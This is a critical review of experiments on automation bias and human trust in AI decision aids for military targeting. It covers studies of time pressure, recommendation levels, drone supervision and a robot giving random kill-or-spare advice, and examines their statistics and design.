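Each participant faced 180 trials, 60 of each type. Participants had 15 seconds to decide in half of the trials and 4 seconds in the other half, and at each speed they worked both with and without AI. The AI's recommendation appeared after they reviewed the scenario and before their final choice. A picture then showed a good or bad outcome, and they rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 to 100.

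Four seconds is probably a demanding limit. In the radar task, cadets took an average of 4.6 seconds in conflict trials, with no need to hurry. It is unclear from the paper whether the four-second clock started when the scenario appeared or only after participants had reviewed it. If it started after the review, the time pressure would have affected the final choice much more than the reading.

If time ran out, the program moved on to the next trial. The paper does not report how often this happened or whether such trials counted as decisions not to attack. An operator who cannot decide in time in effect holds fire, but this is psychologically different from deliberately refusing to attack.

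### No measure of reliance on the AI

Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear attack trials, 1.8% of the clear no-attack trials and 60.3% of the conflict trials. All three rates differed significantly from one another, so the participants understood the scenarios and hesitated in the conflict trials, as intended.

That is the only result on attacks. The analysis included AI support and time pressure as factors, but Salatino and colleagues do not report an effect of either on the attack rate. Researchers often leave out effects that were not significant, so there was probably no large difference. But the paper does not give attack rates for each condition, so readers can't tell whether any effect was close to zero or the estimates were too noisy to show one.

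The attack rate alone would not have shown whether participants relied too much on the AI. The paper does not report how often the AI recommended an attack, how often participants agreed with it, or whether it was ever wrong.

The degrees of freedom imply that the analysis of attacks included only 28 of the 36 participants, and the analysis of responsibility 34. The paper does not explain why the others are missing. If they were the ones who kept running out of time, the analysis lost the participants under the most pressure.

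The clearer results concern felt responsibility:

| Comparison | First condition | Second condition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, then with AI | 75.22 | 69.11 | −6.11 |
| 15 seconds, then 4 seconds | 73.26 | 70.82 | −2.44 |
| Conflict trials only, 15 seconds, then 4 | 73.82 | 70.28 | −3.54 |

AI (p = .002) and time pressure (p = .01) both had significant effects, but the effects were small on a 200-point scale. If the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100, AI lowered the average from about 88 to 85, and time pressure lowered it by little more than one point. On the original scale, the reported statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2 to 10 points for the effect of AI and 0.6 to 4.3 points for time pressure.

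Salatino and colleagues stress that conflict trials were particularly sensitive to time pressure, and the interaction was significant (p = .02). But if the three types of trial counted equally, the drop was 3.5 points in the conflict trials and about 1.9 in the easy trials. A difference that small seems unlikely to change how an operator behaves.

The fall with AI is also much smaller than the 25-point fall in the three-level experiment. Much of this difference may come from how the ratings were collected. The earlier cadets gave one rating per block, when they could think about the machine's help in general. Here participants rated every decision straight after seeing its outcome, which may have drawn their attention to the decision and away from the machine. A participant who has just seen a picture of a bad result may also be rating how he feels about that result.

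The lower responsibility ratings under time pressure do not show that it leads to over-reliance, although the authors treat them in their discussion as support for the idea that it may. A person who gets four seconds to decide may feel less responsible because he had no chance to think. The effect of time pressure is also averaged over trials with and without AI, so half of the trials offered no machine to rely on. The data support a small change in felt responsibility but do not test deference. Lo Bue and colleagues are more careful in the team's later editorial, where they cite the experiment for a shift in responsibility and other work for misplaced trust.

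### Obviously wrong advice

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint with a very similar design, does test whether people defer to the AI. Cadets and officers again decided whether to bomb a position, with or without AI and under high or low time pressure, but the AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. AI assistance made participants more likely to choose a wrong and morally questionable option when the AI recommended it. Time pressure did not increase this effect, and on its own it did not significantly change their moral decisions.

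The first finding is direct evidence of automation bias, specifically errors of commission. The test was conservative in one respect, since people who follow obvious mistakes would presumably follow subtle ones more often. A few glaring errors may also have put participants on guard for the rest of the session, which rarer or better hidden errors would not have done.

The finding on time pressure contradicts what the team had expected, perhaps because the errors were so obvious. If an error takes two seconds to notice, an operator with a four-second limit still has time to catch it. Time pressure should matter more when an operator has to compare several figures or look at an image twice to find the mistake.

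Participants again felt less responsible with AI, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI gave wrong advice. They may have noticed that the decision really depended on them in those trials. The two time-pressure papers describe such similar samples and procedures that they may share participants, so their responsibility results should not count as independent confirmations.

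*Split-Second Decisions* drew its scenarios from 128 situations that, according to its supplement, varied the importance of the target, the risk to civilians, infrastructure and allies, and the consequences of acting or not acting. The number of civilians at risk ranged from 1 to more than 100. Five expert officers judged 30 of the situations morally unproblematic (15 clear attacks and 15 clear refusals) and 55 morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of the 55, and the researchers picked 15 in which at least one of them would have attacked.

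The experts chose to attack only 20% of the time, which the authors take as confirmation that the scenarios were difficult. If the figure refers to the 15 selected scenarios, it means that exactly one officer in five would have attacked in each, since every scenario needed at least one such vote. A majority of four to one is closer to agreement than to a dilemma. (If the figure covers all 55, support for attacking in the selected 15 could have been much higher.)

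This affects how to interpret the 60% attack rate in the earlier time-pressure paper, which also used 15 scenarios of each type. If the scenarios were the same and the 20% refers to them, the participants attacked three times as often as the experts. The AI might have contributed, but so might inexperience or the knowledge that nobody would die. The paper does not give the attack rate without AI, which would help to separate these explanations.

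### Time pressure in other tasks

Salatino and colleagues based their prediction partly on two studies that did not involve strike decisions. In the first, by Rieger and Manzey (2022), people searched X-ray images of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds, with or without a decision-support system. According to Salatino and colleagues' summary, time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had the system, and those who had it agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations.

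That summary fits the first of Rieger and Manzey's two experiments, in which people saw the advice before they inspected the image. In the second, people inspected the image first, and time pressure harmed only those who worked without the system. The second experiment is the better comparison because the Belgian participants also reviewed the scenario before they saw the recommendation. It gives little reason to expect that time pressure would make AI support more harmful.

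Rieger and Manzey's results also cast some doubt on the idea that hurried people rely on machines too much. In both experiments, people working with the system mostly did worse than the system would have done alone, so following it more often could have improved their scores. Such scores are a reasonable way to judge luggage screening, where a bag either contains a weapon or does not, but a poor way to judge conflict trials.

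The other study does support the prediction. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, asked people to choose the best of several uncrewed vehicles for a mission by accepting or rejecting a machine's advice. When participants had 12 seconds instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. They also caught fewer of the machine's errors, according to Salatino and colleagues' summary.

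Tatasciore and Loft also tested making the machine more transparent as a remedy. Participants used the more transparent advice more accurately and trusted it more, but transparency did not reduce the harm from time pressure. Reading an explanation also takes time, so a display that justifies a recommended strike in detail may help an operator who has several minutes but fail to protect one who has seconds.

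These participants had to compare vehicles to find a mistake, whereas in *Split-Second Decisions* the mistakes were meant to be obvious. That difference could explain why time pressure mattered in one task but not the other, although the tasks and participants differed in many other ways. A strike experiment could test this by combining short and long deadlines with both obvious and subtle mistakes.

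An older experiment on planning missile strikes suggests that hurried people may ask for more help without changing how they work. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the time requirements towards the end. Under time pressure, participants asked the automation for help significantly more often, but their problem-solving strategies showed no statistically significant change. The number of requests would therefore be a poor measure of deference, because a planner can ask for more solutions and still reject the bad ones.

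## Command-and-control tasks comparing information aids with recommendations

The Belgian team expected higher levels of assistance to change cadets' choices partly because of older experiments on command and control, the work of directing units and weapons from a screen. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, ran these experiments to learn which parts of an operator's job a machine should do. They found that wrong advice reduces accuracy more when the machine recommends an action than when it only supplies information. The experiments are evidence of how people use advice, but most of the tasks involve no bystanders, so they provide little evidence of how people weigh civilian lives.

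### Pairing enemy units with artillery

In *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), participants saw a map with enemy units, friendly battalions, friendly artillery and a friendly headquarters. In each trial, they had to pick the most dangerous enemy and a friendly unit to engage it.

*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues, 2012) later used the same task and set out its rules. Only artillery could engage an enemy, and only within 20 km. The closest pair of artillery unit and enemy had priority, and distance to headquarters broke ties. Every trial therefore had a correct answer that participants could work out from the map, without considering whether a target was lawful or who was near it.

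Rovira and colleagues compared four aids:

- The information aid listed possible pairings with figures such as the distance between the two units, and left the choice to the participant.
- The low-level recommendation aid listed all the possible pairings in order of priority.
- The medium-level aid showed the top three pairings.
- The high-level aid showed only the best pairing.

The researchers also varied how often the recommendations were correct, using rates of 80% and 60%.

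*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) summarises the results. When the aids were right, they improved accuracy, and recommendations helped more than information did. Recommending the single best pairing helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster, which matters to armies that want to fire sooner after spotting a target. When the aids were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three recommendation aids but not with the information aid.

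An earlier experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) had a similar result. Participants identified and engaged aircraft in an air-defence task. An imperfect machine gave them either information about a target's status or a recommendation about its identity. The machine's mistakes reduced performance more when it gave a recommendation.

The Belgian radar experiment could not have shown this drawback, because its software never gave wrong advice. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers followed some obviously wrong advice, so it is the closer comparison.

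### Why a wrong recommendation costs more

Suppose artillery unit A5 is 6 km from enemy E1, A3 is 9 km from enemy E2, and no other pair is as close. The correct answer is E1 and A5. If an information aid leaves this pairing off its list, the operator still has to compare the remaining options, and she may notice on the map that an enemy close to her artillery is missing from the list. If a recommendation aid displays "E2–A3", she sees a permissible pairing at a reasonable distance, with no sign that a better one exists. To discover the mistake, she has to compare all the pairs herself, which the aid was supposed to make unnecessary.

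Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer a similar explanation. An information aid does not rate the options, so its users keep judging each one themselves, and they can still see the raw data. People given a recommendation may stop judging the options themselves and stop looking for ones the machine has not offered.

However, a failure to look for other options cannot be the whole explanation, because the low-level aid displayed every possible pairing, including the correct one, and accuracy still fell sharply when its ranking was wrong. Ranking the options seems to have been enough to cause the drop.

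This creates a problem for the design advice that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo draw from the experiment. They recommend automating information gathering and analysis to a high level, but automating high-risk decisions only to a "moderate" level that leaves room for the operator's input. Yet in the experiment, bad advice greatly harmed performance at all three levels of recommendation. These results give little reason to expect that replacing one recommended target with a shortlist of three, which might seem moderate, would protect an operator from bad advice. They better support withholding the ranking altogether.

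Systems in use can be far from that. The paper gives the example of THAAD, a US system for intercepting ballistic missiles, which it describes as having relatively high automation in gathering information, analysing it and selecting a decision. The human keeps control mainly over carrying out the action.

The information aid's advantage also depends on the kind of mistake it makes, which Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not describe. Leaving out a pairing is a fairly mild error if the map shows all the units, but displaying 16 km as 6 km could mislead an operator as badly as a wrong recommendation. An error in a casualty estimate is likely to be more dangerous than one in a list of distances, because an operator cannot check the estimate by glancing at a map.

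### When a recommendation is worth the risk

A recommendation can be worse than plain information when it is wrong and still produce more correct decisions overall. Let *r* be the share of trials in which the machine is right. Let *G* be the accuracy that a recommendation gains over plain information in those trials, and *L* the accuracy that it loses in the others. The recommendation produces more correct decisions if

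*rG* > (1 − *r*)*L*.

This is true at 80% reliability if the loss is less than four times the gain, and at 60% if it is less than one and a half times the gain.

The comparison counts every mistake equally, which is reasonable if a mistake means sending the second-best artillery unit, but not if following wrong advice kills bystanders while following right advice only saves some time or ammunition. If each mistake caused by wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as each extra correct decision does good, the condition becomes *rG* > (1 − *r*)*kL*. With *k* = 10 and 80% reliability, a recommendation is worth having only if *L* is less than two-fifths of *G*.

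Making an aid more reliable does not remove the problem. Rovira and colleagues found that wrong recommendations did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo call this a paradox of decision automation, because operators are more likely to follow an error uncritically when errors are rarer.

The more reliable machine may still lead to fewer mistakes in total because it gives wrong advice less often, even though each piece of its wrong advice is more likely to cause a mistake. For example, if people get 50% of the wrong-advice trials right with the 80% machine and 65% right with the 60% machine, then over 100 trials they make 10 mistakes on wrong-advice trials with the better machine (50% of 20) and 14 with the worse one (35% of 40).

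### Forty wrong recommendations in 200 trials

In a 2012 study, Parasuraman and colleagues tested 100 adults, aged 18 to 28, on the pairing task, with 10 seconds for each decision. Everyone did 50 trials without help, then 50 with recommendations that were always right, then 200 in which 160 recommendations were right and 40 were wrong. Before the trials with recommendations, the researchers told participants that the machine was highly but not perfectly reliable.

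The study's main purpose was to compare two genetic groups of 50 people each. One group had variants of the DBH gene associated with low activity of an enzyme that converts dopamine into norepinephrine, and the other had variants associated with high activity. The percentages of correct decisions were:

| | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | 83.9 | 82.5 |
| Advice always right | 94.0 | 93.6 |
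| Advice right 80% of the time, all trials | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| – trials with right advice | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| – trials with wrong advice | 86.5 | 75.4 |

Even the imperfect machine made people more accurate overall. Both groups also did better than the machine alone, which would have scored 80% in the last 200 trials. In Rieger and Manzey's luggage-screening experiments, though, people working with the system mostly did worse than the system alone. One possible reason is that participants in the pairing task could check a recommendation against a few distances on a map.

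Accuracy was 15 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice in the high-activity group, and 4 points lower in the low-activity group. Parasuraman and colleagues use this difference to measure automation bias, but it exaggerates the bias because it includes the accuracy people gain from right advice. Compared with working unaided, people in the high-activity group were about 7 points less accurate when the advice was wrong, and people in the low-activity group were almost 3 points more accurate.

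Decisions probably improved under wrong advice because of practice. The unaided trials always came first, and participants had done at least 100 trials, besides their training, before they saw any wrong advice. Practice probably also hides some of the damage from wrong advice in the high-activity group. To show how much, the study would have needed some unaided trials near the end.

The absolute numbers are also smaller than readers may expect from the term "automation bias". People in the high-activity group made about 10 errors on the 40 trials with wrong advice, so on average they followed it at most about 10 times. At their unaided error rate, they would have made 7 errors on 40 trials. The paper does not report how many errors matched the machine's recommendation, which would have measured deference more directly.

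### Whether participants checked the advice

Participants could click a button to see the distances between the recommended enemy unit, the friendly unit and the headquarters. While the advice was always right, they almost never clicked it. In the next 200 trials, both groups still rarely checked correct recommendations, but the low-activity group checked wrong ones more than twice as often as the high-activity group.

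Nothing on the screen marked a recommendation as wrong. If members of the low-activity group had simply been more careful, they would have checked more of the right recommendations too. They probably noticed something odd on the map and clicked to confirm it. If so, the button mostly helped people who were already suspicious.

Participants may have judged the advice for themselves without clicking, since they could compare distances by eye. They also got about 6% of the trials wrong even when the advice was always right, which cannot happen to someone who accepts every recommendation in time. But a verification button would be a weak safeguard for an operator who sees nothing unusual, and weaker still if the evidence for a target came from intercepted messages or a statistical model, because the operator would have no map on which the error might stand out.

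The genetic result needs much more caution than the finding that people make more mistakes when advice is wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues selected the 100 participants from 795 people to get two opposite combinations of gene variants, which makes the gene look more important than it would among ordinary operators. They think working memory may explain the effect, but they did not measure it. They also note that other genes once linked to similar abilities have shown weak and inconsistent associations in later meta-analyses, and they ask for a replication, preferably with a larger sample, before anyone selects or trains operators on this basis. The paper also contains at least one statistical slip, pairing an F value of 62.7 with p = .01 when an F that large would imply a far smaller p.

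### One operator and four aircraft

In the pairing task, participants made one decision at a time and nothing happened until they chose. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a report for Boeing, describes an experiment with a busier task. One operator supervised four highly autonomous drones at once and had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. The experiment compared four levels of decision support and varied how often the operator had to replan the mission.

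At the highest level, the software acted unless the operator intervened, which is called management by exception. This level gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to drones mistakenly destroying more friendly targets.

Both results could arise because the system acts by default. It loses no time waiting for a busy operator, but it also doesn't wait when it is about to make a serious mistake. A score based mainly on targets destroyed and deadlines met would favour this system, but a commander whose own troops were under the drones might not. Mistaken attacks on friendly targets are the closest these older experiments come to collateral damage, although an operator who overlooks a friendly target has not decided that its loss is acceptable.

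Operators performed worst with a level of automation that the researchers had expected to work well. It predicted when operators would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce their workload. The predictions appeared on a graphic of all four drones' schedules, and operators responded by trying to perfect the whole plan when they should have dealt with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed.

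Information aids, like recommendations, can do harm. The display of predictions here was meant to help, but it drew attention to the wrong problem and did harm, even though the drones still waited for the operator. The risk scale in the Belgian radar task, which showed only the danger from attacking, may have done similar harm.

Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones had to wait for the operator. Most of the waiting came from the operator's lack of situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on, which was the largest cause across the levels of support and replanning tempos. They conclude that this limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. More automation can take over tasks, but the operator still needs time to understand each drone's situation before correcting it.

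Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 work on Tomahawk missile operators as an example of how demanding it is to supervise several weapons. They argue that such operators will need automated support. A heavy workload is therefore a reason to give operators higher levels of assistance, but it also leaves them less time to catch the machine's errors.

### Advice, consent and veto

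Rebensky and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, separated levels that Mitchell and colleagues' summary results combine. Their participants supervised four drones that flew over a desert town and photographed soldiers. They had to make sure each soldier was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a route without enemies for a supply convoy. No one attacked anything, but the rule of distinction depends on labelling.

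The drones found most of the soldiers by themselves at every level, so even the "manual" level was not fully unaided. The levels differed in what happened next:

| Level | What the software did | What the participant did | Wrong routes chosen | Rated effectiveness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reported a soldier | Chose and confirmed a label | 4 of 41 | 3.7 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | Chose and confirmed a label | 0 of 41 | 3.3 |
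| Consent | Preselected a label | Confirmed or changed it | 1 of 41 | 4.1 |
| Veto | Labelled and confirmed | Could review and change it | 2 of 41 | 3.7 |

The analysis included 41 people, about half of whom had never operated a drone. Each worked at all four levels, in varying orders, on five-minute missions. In each mission, the drones missed two soldiers, and at the three higher levels they mislabelled two of the 24 they found.

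Participants identified significantly more soldiers correctly at the consent and veto levels than at the manual and advice levels, and they also reported less stress and a lower workload. Results did not differ significantly between manual and advice, or between consent and veto.

The better performance partly reflects the scoring. A participant who did nothing would have had 22 of the 24 labels right at the veto level, because the software had already entered them, and none at the manual level. Participants had five minutes to label 24 soldiers while watching four video feeds, an average of 12.5 seconds per soldier, so the software's speed alone could have raised the score. The result is good evidence that automation helped the team label more soldiers in time, but not that participants judged them better.

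According to the results section, participants left more of the software's labelling mistakes about soldiers uncorrected as the level of assistance increased, and they left the most at the veto level. At that level they also found the fewest of the soldiers whom the drones had missed, even though the software had taken over most of their work. They could have used the spare time to search the video feeds, and some said that the veto level helped them do so.

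The paper is inconsistent about whether advice or consent was better for catching mistakes. In the results section, uncorrected labels rise with each level, which would favour advice, but in the discussion, consent has the best correction rate. Veto did worst in both accounts.

The software supplied the same judgement at the advice and consent levels. At the advice level, it told the participant when it had classified a soldier as an enemy, and the participant had to select "enemy" from a menu. At the consent level, the menu was already set to "enemy". This small change lowered workload and stress and raised the score, and participants considered consent significantly more effective than advice. Policy documents would describe both levels as having a human in the loop, but at the consent level a participant could label a soldier as an enemy without selecting that label.

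Rebensky and colleagues suggest that the best level may depend on the risk, with consent for reconnaissance and advice for missile strikes. The middle levels' apparent advantage in route choices rests on numbers too small to support it. On a simple paired test, even the largest difference, four wrong routes with manual and none with advice, would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the level had no effect.

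They also propose that the software could display its confidence in each label, so that operators would know which ones to review. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) gives some reason for doubt. In its experiment, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a mission. Explaining the machine's advice made people use it more accurately, but adding confidence information did not.

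### Trust ratings and what they miss

Participants in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment corrected fewer of the software's mistakes at the veto level, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between levels (p = .26). A trust questionnaire would therefore have been little help in detecting the problem.

The researchers had also excluded six people because their trust ratings, or the number of photographs they took themselves, were far from the average. This is awkward in a study of trust because it removes some of the people who reacted most strongly to the machine. The researchers used the photographs to measure distrust, on the theory that people who doubt the drones take their own pictures. But they recognise that participants with more free time can also take more pictures.

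Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) had trouble changing operators' trust in a machine even when they changed its quality (*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*). They tested 22 trained US Army drone operators in the Army's flight simulator. Each operator spent an hour searching for an important target in an area full of civilians on foot, while a new identification system raised alerts about enemy armoured vehicles. The operators had to confirm or reject each alert, but they did not decide whether to strike.

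The alerts were correct 90% of the time for half of the operators and 70% of the time for the other half. Average scores on two standard trust questionnaires were almost the same in both groups (p = .77 and p = .82). The researchers had expected a difference of one standard deviation but found less than a fifth of that.

The system's accuracy did affect some answers. Operators with the more accurate system agreed more strongly that it analysed problems consistently and that, when uncertain, they believed it rather than themselves. These reactions are sensible, but they come from two individual questions analysed with one-tailed tests, so they are weaker evidence than the full questionnaires.

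The small sample is one reason not to conclude that accuracy has no effect on trust. The team planned to recruit 34 operators, but the pandemic limited them to 22, which gave them only about a 60% chance of detecting even the large effect they expected. The hour-long mission may also have given operators too little experience of the system's errors. If the system raised ten alerts, for example, an operator would see one false alarm at 90% accuracy and three at 70%.

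Each operator also used only one version of the system, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the 2012 pairing experiment, where the same people received perfect advice and then 40 wrong recommendations, reliability strongly affected trust. People who trusted the machine more also checked its advice less often (a correlation of −.64). An operator who has used only one targeting system is more like Wilson and colleagues' participants, and may have little idea whether it is unusually good or bad.

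Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggested targets but report only the questionnaire results. It is therefore unknown whether operators with the less accurate system checked its alerts more carefully without trusting it any less.

Wilson and colleagues do report that the system's accuracy affected trust more when operators were tired. The operators took part in the evening, mostly after a working day of more than 12 hours. Trust was 5 points higher with the better system among the most tired operators, and 0.4 points higher among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fatigue makes operators more sensitive to a machine's accuracy. But they divided 22 people into six groups by tiredness and system, an average of fewer than four per group. They also used ratings of tiredness from after the mission, and spending an hour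 rejecting false alarms may have tired some of the operators.

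## Unreliable advice on whether to kill

In the artillery-pairing experiments, the machine was right in at least 60% of trials and participants could check its advice against a map. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which a robot gave random advice and participants had only their memory to check it against. They judged whether a site held enemies or civilians, then heard the robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, they changed their judgement in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. But the procedure gave them good reasons to believe the robot and almost no way to find out that its advice was random.

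### Twelve sites and a robot partner

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, who were mostly women and had an average age of 21. The second took place online with 423 American adults, whose average age was 42.

Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed up one after another, for 650 milliseconds each and with no gaps. Four had a tick, which meant enemies, and four had a tilde (~), which meant civilian allies. One photograph from the middle of the series then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen. The rest of the trial had four steps:

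1. The participant chose "enemy" or "ally" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. The robot agreed or disagreed.
3. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence rating.
4. The robot commented on the second choice, and the participant fired a missile or withdrew.

Before the task, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. The instructions said that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing. Participants never learned whether their decisions had been right.

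The robot could not process images. Its program made it agree with the participant's first judgement in half the trials and disagree in the other half, whatever the correct answer was, so its opinion was about as accurate as a coin toss. The robot told participants that its makers had programmed it to process this kind of imagery, that it could make mistakes, and that the participants would make the final decisions.

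### How often participants changed their minds

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Judgement reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Fired or withdrew against own first judgement after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First judgements correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Second judgements correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

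UC Merced's press statement, *Study* (2024), reports that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds. The figure is a share of trials, not people, so some participants may have given in almost every time and others hardly ever.

The fall in accuracy also applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, participants nearly always kept their first answer, so their accuracy barely changed. Across all laboratory trials, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63%.

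Participants' confidence rose by about 16 points when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Those who kept their judgement when it disagreed lost 8 to 9 points. Those who changed their judgement had started out less sure, with an average confidence of about 50, compared with 66 or 67 for those who kept it. After the change, their confidence stayed at about 48 in the laboratory and rose by only 4 points online, so many of them were still very unsure who was at the site when they made the final decision about the missile.

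### How worthless advice lowers accuracy

For every 100 laboratory trials in which the robot disagreed, the participants' first judgements should have been right in about 72, because the robot's advice did not depend on the truth. The participants reversed 58 judgements and ended up with 54 right answers, a net loss of 18. They must therefore have turned 38 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones (38 + 20 = 58 and 38 − 20 = 18).

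Random advice does damage here because a person who is right more often than not has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Let *q* be the accuracy of the first judgements and *s* the share of judgements that people reverse. If they reverse right and wrong judgements equally often, their accuracy falls by

*s*(2*q* − 1).

For the laboratory figures, this is 0.583 × 0.442, or about 26 points. The actual fall was smaller because participants resisted the robot more often when they were right, reversing about 53% of their right judgements and 71% of their wrong ones. They kept the other 47% or so of their right judgements, a share that Raees and Papangelis call relative self-reliance.

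The online figures are less consistent with each other than the laboratory figures. The formula gives a fall of 20 points, but the reported fall is 23.7, which implies that participants reversed right judgements more often than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, based on their statistical model. The laboratory figures are therefore a better guide to how well people resisted bad advice.

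### Switching to "enemy" and switching to "ally"

In both experiments, participants were less willing to abandon a judgement of "ally" than one of "enemy". In their final decisions, too, the odds of going against a first judgement were a little over twice as high if that judgement was "enemy". Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They suggest that people may be less easily swayed by bad advice to do harm than by bad advice not to.

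If so, the robot may have reduced the number of missiles fired while making it more likely that a missile hit the wrong people. The paper does not report the attack rate, so this is a guess.

### What a human-like appearance added

The laboratory robot was a life-size humanoid with a moving face, arms and torso. About half the participants sat two metres from it, and the rest saw an animated version of the same size projected in the room. The robot's physical presence made no significant difference to participants' judgements, decisions to fire or confidence.

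The online experiment compared three animated robots. When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed 67.9% of their judgements with a humanoid, 68.9% with a box-like machine that spoke the same lines, and 65.1% with a box that explained the task aloud but gave its verdicts only as text.

The paper concludes that human-like interaction modestly increased trust, and that even a small effect could matter if armies use such systems widely. The evidence for this is weak. The gap between the humanoid and the text-only box is 2.8 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 even if every trial is treated as independent. The paper's statistical test was significant, but it measured how much participants' behaviour differed between trials in which the robot disagreed with them and trials in which it agreed, so the agreement trials could account for some of the effect. The text-only box also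 changed nearly as many judgements as a humanoid that talked and gestured. This finding is more important because software on an operator's screen has no face either.

### Whether participants should have known better

The participants trusted the robot more than its accuracy justified, which Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust. This is also the kind of automation bias that leads to errors of commission. But the participants did not know how accurate the robot was, and several parts of the procedure made it look competent. The robot claimed it could process the images, turned towards them as if looking, and agreed with the participant in the practice trial.

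If a person is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, it is sensible to switch when the robot disagrees. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task, giving it an average of 3.8 on a five-point scale and themselves 2.9. The paper cites such ratings against the objection that people were merely conforming, since those who thought more highly of the robot's intelligence or ability also gave in more often. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

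The paper also argues that participants could have inferred that the robot was faulty, because it said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreement was weak evidence. A participant who is right in 65% of trials, the online average, would disagree with a flawless robot in the other 35%, or about 4 trials out of 12. This robot disagreed in 6. Few people would notice the difference, especially as they did not know how accurate they were.

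The robot's admission was also vague. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports medical experiments in which explicit warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI. In one experiment, participants were told what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A robot that says only that it can make mistakes leaves people to guess whether it is wrong 2% of the time or 50%.

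These objections count more against the claim that people are gullible about machines than against the practical warning. A defective targeting system would probably also come with assurances that it can process the images, and it might perform well in a demonstration. Operators who never learn whom they killed would have as little chance of discovering the defect as these participants had.

### Other limits and the authors' replies

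No participants were recruited for military experience, and the paper recommends that future studies include soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Expertise could well change the result, since Israeli personnel using a replica of a targeting system showed algorithm aversion.

Nobody could die in the simulation, so participants might not have taken it seriously. Holbrook and colleagues reply that participants said they did, both in surveys and in interviews after the laboratory sessions, and that their reluctance to switch to "enemy" supports this. That is fairly convincing evidence of effort, but it does not show how participants would behave under the stress of a real attack. Holbrook and colleagues accept that the task was not particularly stressful.

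The researchers also say that the task does not model how armed forces identify targets. It was a memory test, and participants could no longer see the evidence when the robot spoke. An analyst with a drone feed can often replay the video or ask a colleague to look. The researchers had also adjusted the difficulty so that participants would be neither very sure nor completely unsure, which makes advice especially influential. The reversal rates of 58% and 67% are therefore weak evidence of how often a drone crew would reverse its decisions.

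The experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people trust machines more than they trust other people. The researchers grant that it is uncontroversial for uncertain people to change their minds when someone disagrees. But they find it remarkable how often participants did so, given the simulated stakes and how unreliable the advice was.

One response would be to focus on making the AI more accurate. Holbrook and colleagues think this may work for narrow problems but are less hopeful about decisions that require understanding the whole situation. Training data can contain human biases, and developers cannot measure accuracy properly if, for example, an army counts the people it kills as combatants unless someone proves otherwise.

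They also suggest changing the procedure, either by making people deliberate before they see the advice or by showing it only on request. Their own results make the first remedy look less promising. Participants had already made a judgement and rated their confidence before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed most of the judgements it disputed. A longer period of deliberation might help more, but participants still could not look again at a photograph they had seen for 650 milliseconds.

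### Orders to shoot from a person, a robot and a computer

*To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Camacho, Bolton and colleagues, 2023) did include a human adviser. The researchers wanted to know how soldiers would respond if machines replaced part of a tank crew. Their 14 participants were five university students, five officer trainees and four active-duty soldiers. In each of 54 trials, participants had 20 seconds to decide whether to click on armed robots or drones to shoot at them. They took instructions in turn from a person, a small humanoid robot and an automated computer voice, and the researchers warned them that the instructions might be wrong.

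Participants correctly identified 98% to 100% of targets and made the right decision about shooting in 93% to 97% of trials, regardless of who or what gave the instructions. Despite its title, the paper does not report how often participants complied or how many instructions were wrong, so the high accuracy could mean that participants ignored wrong instructions or that the instructions were usually right.

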